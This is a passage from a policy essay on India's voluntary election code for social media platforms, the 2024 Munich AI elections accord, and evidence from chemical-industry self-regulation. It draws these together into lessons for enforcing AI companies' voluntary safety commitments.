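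The platforms also promised to act only on valid legal orders under "electoral laws", but many of the Model Code's rules have no statute behind them. Shortly before the companies presented the code, the Commission asked Facebook to remove advertisements by Om Prakash Sharma, a BJP legislator in Delhi, that showed an Indian pilot who had just returned from captivity in Pakistan. According to Sabrang India, Facebook's policy director asked which legal provision the advertisements had violated. Facebook could still reasonably ask that question under the code it signed soon afterwards. The Commission could censure a politician without citing a legal provision, but it had no such power over Facebook.

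No one is responsible for deciding whether a platform has broken the code, and there is no penalty for breaking it. The Commission chooses which posts to report, and the companies' own association coordinates compliance. In April 2019 former officials, including two former chief election commissioners, joined civil society groups in criticising the Commission for settling these arrangements without public input.

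### From a district office to a platform

The Election Commission of India's slides *Social Media & Fakes News* (2024) describe how a complaint reaches a platform. A district committee that spots an unlawful post reports it to the state's chief electoral officer, whose staff forward it to the Commission in New Delhi. Only the Commission's own officers may contact the platform, and they need a link, the clause the post breaks and, for a clip in a regional language, an English transcript. These steps protect users from careless requests, but the three-hour deadline starts only when the platform hears about the post. The Quint's *Social Media's Commitments for Elections 2019* (2019) noted that a post can go viral within three hours.

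During the 2019 election the platforms took down 909 posts after reports from the Commission. Scroll counts 650 on Facebook, 220 on Twitter, 31 on ShareChat, five on YouTube and three on WhatsApp, whose encrypted private messages officials mostly can't see. Scroll's breakdown of the reasons for removal appears to cover all platforms, but its figures add up to 650, so they almost certainly describe Facebook alone. If so, 555 of Facebook's removals (85 per cent) were for political posts or advertisements in the silence period, 43 were for misinformation to voters and 11 were for hate speech. The companies mainly enforced the silence-period rule, which is the easiest to check because posts are time-stamped.

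There is little evidence on whether platforms met the three-hour deadline. Just after voting began in April, Business Standard reported that 39 complaints were still open with Twitter and eight with Facebook. Twitter had removed two posts by then. The Commission doesn't seem to have published how many reports the platforms handled within three hours.

Facebook could do much more when it chose to. On 1 April 2019, it used its own rules to remove over 700 pages, groups and accounts for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", according to DFRLab's *#ElectionWatch*. Several large ones supported the BJP, and several dozen smaller pages had links to Congress. One page can publish thousands of posts, so the removals probably affected more content than all the Commission's reports combined.

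A comparable total for 2024 is hard to find. A citizen, Ashlesh Biradar, used India's freedom of information law to ask how many removal orders the Commission had sent, and Heeralal Samariya, the chief information commissioner, set out the answers when he rejected Biradar's appeals. *Ashlesh Biradar vs Election Commission Of India* (Samariya, 2025) lists 23 orders to X, formerly Twitter, between January 2023 and 19 April 2024, five of them about the general election. A companion decision lists 21 to Facebook, two of them about the general election. The count stops on the day voting began, just as the busiest period was starting, so these figures don't show that platforms had become cleaner since 2019.

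Biradar also asked which law let the Commission order removals, and it cited the Voluntary Code. When asked whether the people who wrote the posts got a hearing or could appeal, it replied that no such information was available. ThePrint reported that the Commission had also refused to release its correspondence with platforms after the companies objected. A voluntary code can thus let officials avoid the procedures that a legal power would require, as well as letting companies avoid legal duties.

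X broke some of this secrecy in April 2024 by publishing orders it had received from the Commission. On 2 and 3 April the Commission had ordered X to remove four posts by parties and politicians, among them a BJP leader in Bihar. On 10 April it warned that leaving the posts up would violate the Voluntary Code, according to NDTV's *Poll Body Orders X To Take Down Select Posts Of YSR Congress*. When X announced on 16 April that it was publishing the orders, it said that it disagreed with them but had withheld the posts for the rest of the election.

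One post, by the opposition Aam Aadmi Party, showed Modi beside a news headline about a company that had bought electoral bonds, a form of anonymous political donation, days after its director was arrested. The Commission ordered X to remove the post, relying partly on the Model Code's vague clause about private life and unverified allegations. The Quint, which wrote the headline, noted in *Election Commission Orders X To Take Down Posts by AAP, YSRCP* (2024) that platforms may have no legal duty to obey such orders. X complied anyway, perhaps because the government has other powers over it.

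### Advertisements the code did not catch

The clause on certificates covers advertisements that name a party or candidate, but neither the Commission nor the election act defines political advertising. Amber Sinha (2024) explains in *Dispatches on Tech and Democracy* that companies wrote their own definitions, and that the code leaves out surrogate advertising, where supporters pay for promotion that a party doesn't formally fund. The fine for spending money on a candidate's behalf without permission is 500 rupees, about six dollars.

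In March 2019 The Quint found that privately run pages, two of them named after Modi or his radio programme, were the top political advertisers on Facebook. Two pages had spent nearly 30 million rupees on about 6,000 advertisements in 30 days. Deccan Herald's *Surrogate ads used to boost BJP on Facebook* summarises an Al Jazeera investigation, which found that a company funded by the conglomerate Reliance had paid to promote the BJP before the 2019 election and nine state elections.

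Checks on content failed too. In May 2024 the campaign group Ekō and India Civil Watch International submitted 22 test advertisements with AI-generated images to Meta, Facebook's owner. Ekō's *Meta fails to stop violent and inflammatory AI-generated ads targeting Indian voters* reports that they included calls to kill Muslims and to execute an opposition leader, and that Meta approved 14 of the 22 during the silence period. The test was deliberately extreme and does not measure how many such advertisements real campaigns buy, but it shows that Meta's filters missed material that needed no legal expertise to reject. The Voluntary Code wouldn't have helped, because it relies on the Commission to notice an advertisement after it appears.

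### A legal deadline takes over

The code was still in use in October 2025, when the Election Commission of India told platforms in a press note, *General Election to Legislative Assembly of Bihar and Bye-election* (2025), that it applied to the elections then under way. But the list of signatories in the August 2024 slides was already out of date, because it included Koo, an Indian rival to Twitter that had closed the month before.

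By April 2026 the Commission was relying on statutes. Its press note on five state and territorial elections, *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026), doesn't mention the Voluntary Code. It cites the Information Technology Act, the rules under it and the Model Code, and reports that state officers with powers under the act had dealt with over 11,000 posts and links in five weeks. That figure includes police cases and published rebuttals, so it isn't comparable with the 909 removals of 2019, but the scale is clearly larger. In February the government had made the three-hour limit a legal duty for flagged unlawful content, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). Nobody appears to have withdrawn the Voluntary Code, but it now has little role in enforcement.

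The new system is faster but not clearly fairer. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) criticises Sahyog, a government portal through which many agencies can send takedown notices, for its lack of transparency and safeguards. In March 2026 police in Kerala asked platforms to remove posts about an official election document that had been sent to parties with the state BJP's seal on it. Officials admitted the seal was a clerical error, but the police complained in their notices that the posts "insult the Election Commission of India". South First, which published *BJP seal on ECI document*, was one of the outlets whose posts the police wanted removed. During an election, the state's police work under the Commission, so the Commission's own officers were trying to suppress reports of its mistake.

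### The Munich accord

At a security conference in Munich in February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections. Their eight promises included developing ways to mark AI-generated material, assessing their models for election risks, detecting and responding to deceptive content, and telling the public what they were doing.

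The Brennan Center, an American institute that works on voting and democracy, reviewed the results in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). About 85 per cent of the companies replied to Mark Warner, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, but fewer than half sent an update to the accord's website, and 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. The companies apparently took a question from a senator, who could call a hearing, more seriously than one from a think tank.

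Across the three rounds, companies that replied addressed about two-thirds of the commitments on average. Google gave specifics, including a contribution of 25 million euros to a fund for fact-checkers. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no particular measures. The Brennan Center accepted whatever companies told it, so its ratings reflect what they reported and not what they did. It had little choice, because the accord had no agreed measures and gave outsiders no right to audit. The review recommends that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits, which would stop each company from choosing and paying its own auditor.

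The Indian code was less ambitious than the Munich accord but easier to use because, unlike the accord, it gave the platforms a named counterpart who could send them a specific post and wait for a reply.

### An older industry code

The data on the two election codes are not good enough to show whether signing changed what companies did, but the chemical industry does have such data. In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes covering areas such as pollution and plant safety, and required its members to participate. In the early years, members did not have to undergo outside inspections and faced no explicit penalties.

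*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. It used the emissions that plants report to the US federal government each year, weighted by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies with relatively dirty plants were more likely to join. Members did not cut emissions faster than non-members, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly.

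One objection is that companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from others in ways the data don't capture. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look worse. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) addressed the first problem in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using 3,278 plants and data up to 2001. They found that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to comparable plants. But in a companion paper, they found that participation cut accidents by about 69 per cent, or three a year for every 100 plants.

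The two results fit together if companies keep the promises that also serve their own interests. An explosion destroys the company's property and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. If AI companies behave similarly, voluntary commitments will do more to prevent embarrassing public failures than to reduce risks that stay hidden or fall on outsiders. Penalties may also affect who joins. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes in 2003 and found that more polluting companies tended to join unless the association could credibly threaten to expel them.

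### Where parties and AI companies differ

The Commission has a stronger record with parties than with platforms. Several differences suggest that AI companies would be harder to enforce against than either, though this is an inference from the two records.

The most obvious difference is that AI companies' breaches are harder to see. A minister who breaks the Model Code usually wants an audience, and rival parties are watching. The platforms' breaches were also fairly visible, since anybody could check whether a post was still up. But an AI company can skip a test without any outsider noticing, and its rivals rarely know enough to complain. Whoever enforces AI companies' commitments therefore can't wait for complaints and needs people or instruments inside the company.

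The Model Code's ban on new grants also lasts only about ten weeks, which is partly why ministers put up with it, and the Commission can borrow officials for that long. AI companies compete all year, so an enforcement body needs permanent staff, and a company asked to hold back a model doesn't know when the restraint will end. The lack of an end date is one reason a pause is harder to accept than the Model Code. A fixed period with a review, like the six weeks Anthropic chose in November, would be closer to what Indian parties accept.

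A party that wants to govern India has to win votes there under the Commission's supervision, but AI companies sell in many countries and can release a model in one before another. A national regulator therefore has most power over companies that need its market. Companies also make different promises in different countries. Facebook resisted switching off political advertisements for two days before Indian polls, but it stopped accepting new ones for a week before the 2020 American election. Voters often punish parties for reasons unrelated to the Model Code, but they can still remove a party that broke the rules to stay in power, which they can't do to an AI company.

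The Commission's control of officials matters just as much. During an election it can transfer a police chief or send a squad to take down a banner. Under the Voluntary Code it could only send the platforms requests, and the number of cases grew enormously once officers used statutory powers. A body enforcing AI companies' commitments without such powers would need to control something the companies want. In a paper on AI self-regulation in India, Amlan Mohanty proposes making voluntary commitments a condition of public contracts, though a company with enough private customers could do without those contracts.

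Finally, some harm from AI would be permanent. The Commission can order a fresh vote, as it did in Dahod in 2024. It can't undo a speech, but voters get another chance within five years. Nobody can recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them, or bring back people killed by a weapon that a model helped to design. A fine also can't exceed what a company is worth, so even a penalty that is sure to be imposed may be far smaller than the damage. An enforcer has to act on these risks before a model is released, or before the company's own staff use it, whereas the Commission mostly acts after a breach.

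### What makes AI companies easier to enforce against

Some differences could make AI companies easier to oversee than election candidates. More than 8,000 candidates stood in India's 2024 general election, while only a few companies train the most capable models. One assessor could know each company well and compare how two of them handle the same danger.

AI companies keep written records of much of what they do. Anthropic could search its models' old transcripts for signs of a break-in, and a log can show when a filter was off. The Commission has no comparable record of what a minister told a district officer in private. But a company controls its own logs, so whoever enforces its commitments would need a rule against deleting them and the right to inspect them without asking first.

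An AI referee also has more time to rule, because a company that skipped a test in March will usually still be selling the model in September, whereas a ruling on a campaign speech loses most of its value after polling day. Unless the danger is immediate, the referee can take a few weeks to write proper reasons and still change what the company does next.

The orders would also restrict speech less. The Commission's dispute with X was about whether voters could read criticism of politicians, and a referee that decides such a case wrongly damages the election it is supposed to protect. Requiring a company to test a model, guard its weights or delay a release doesn't stop anybody from criticising the government. That removes one of the best reasons for keeping a referee weak, provided its powers cover only safeguards and not what a model may say about politics.
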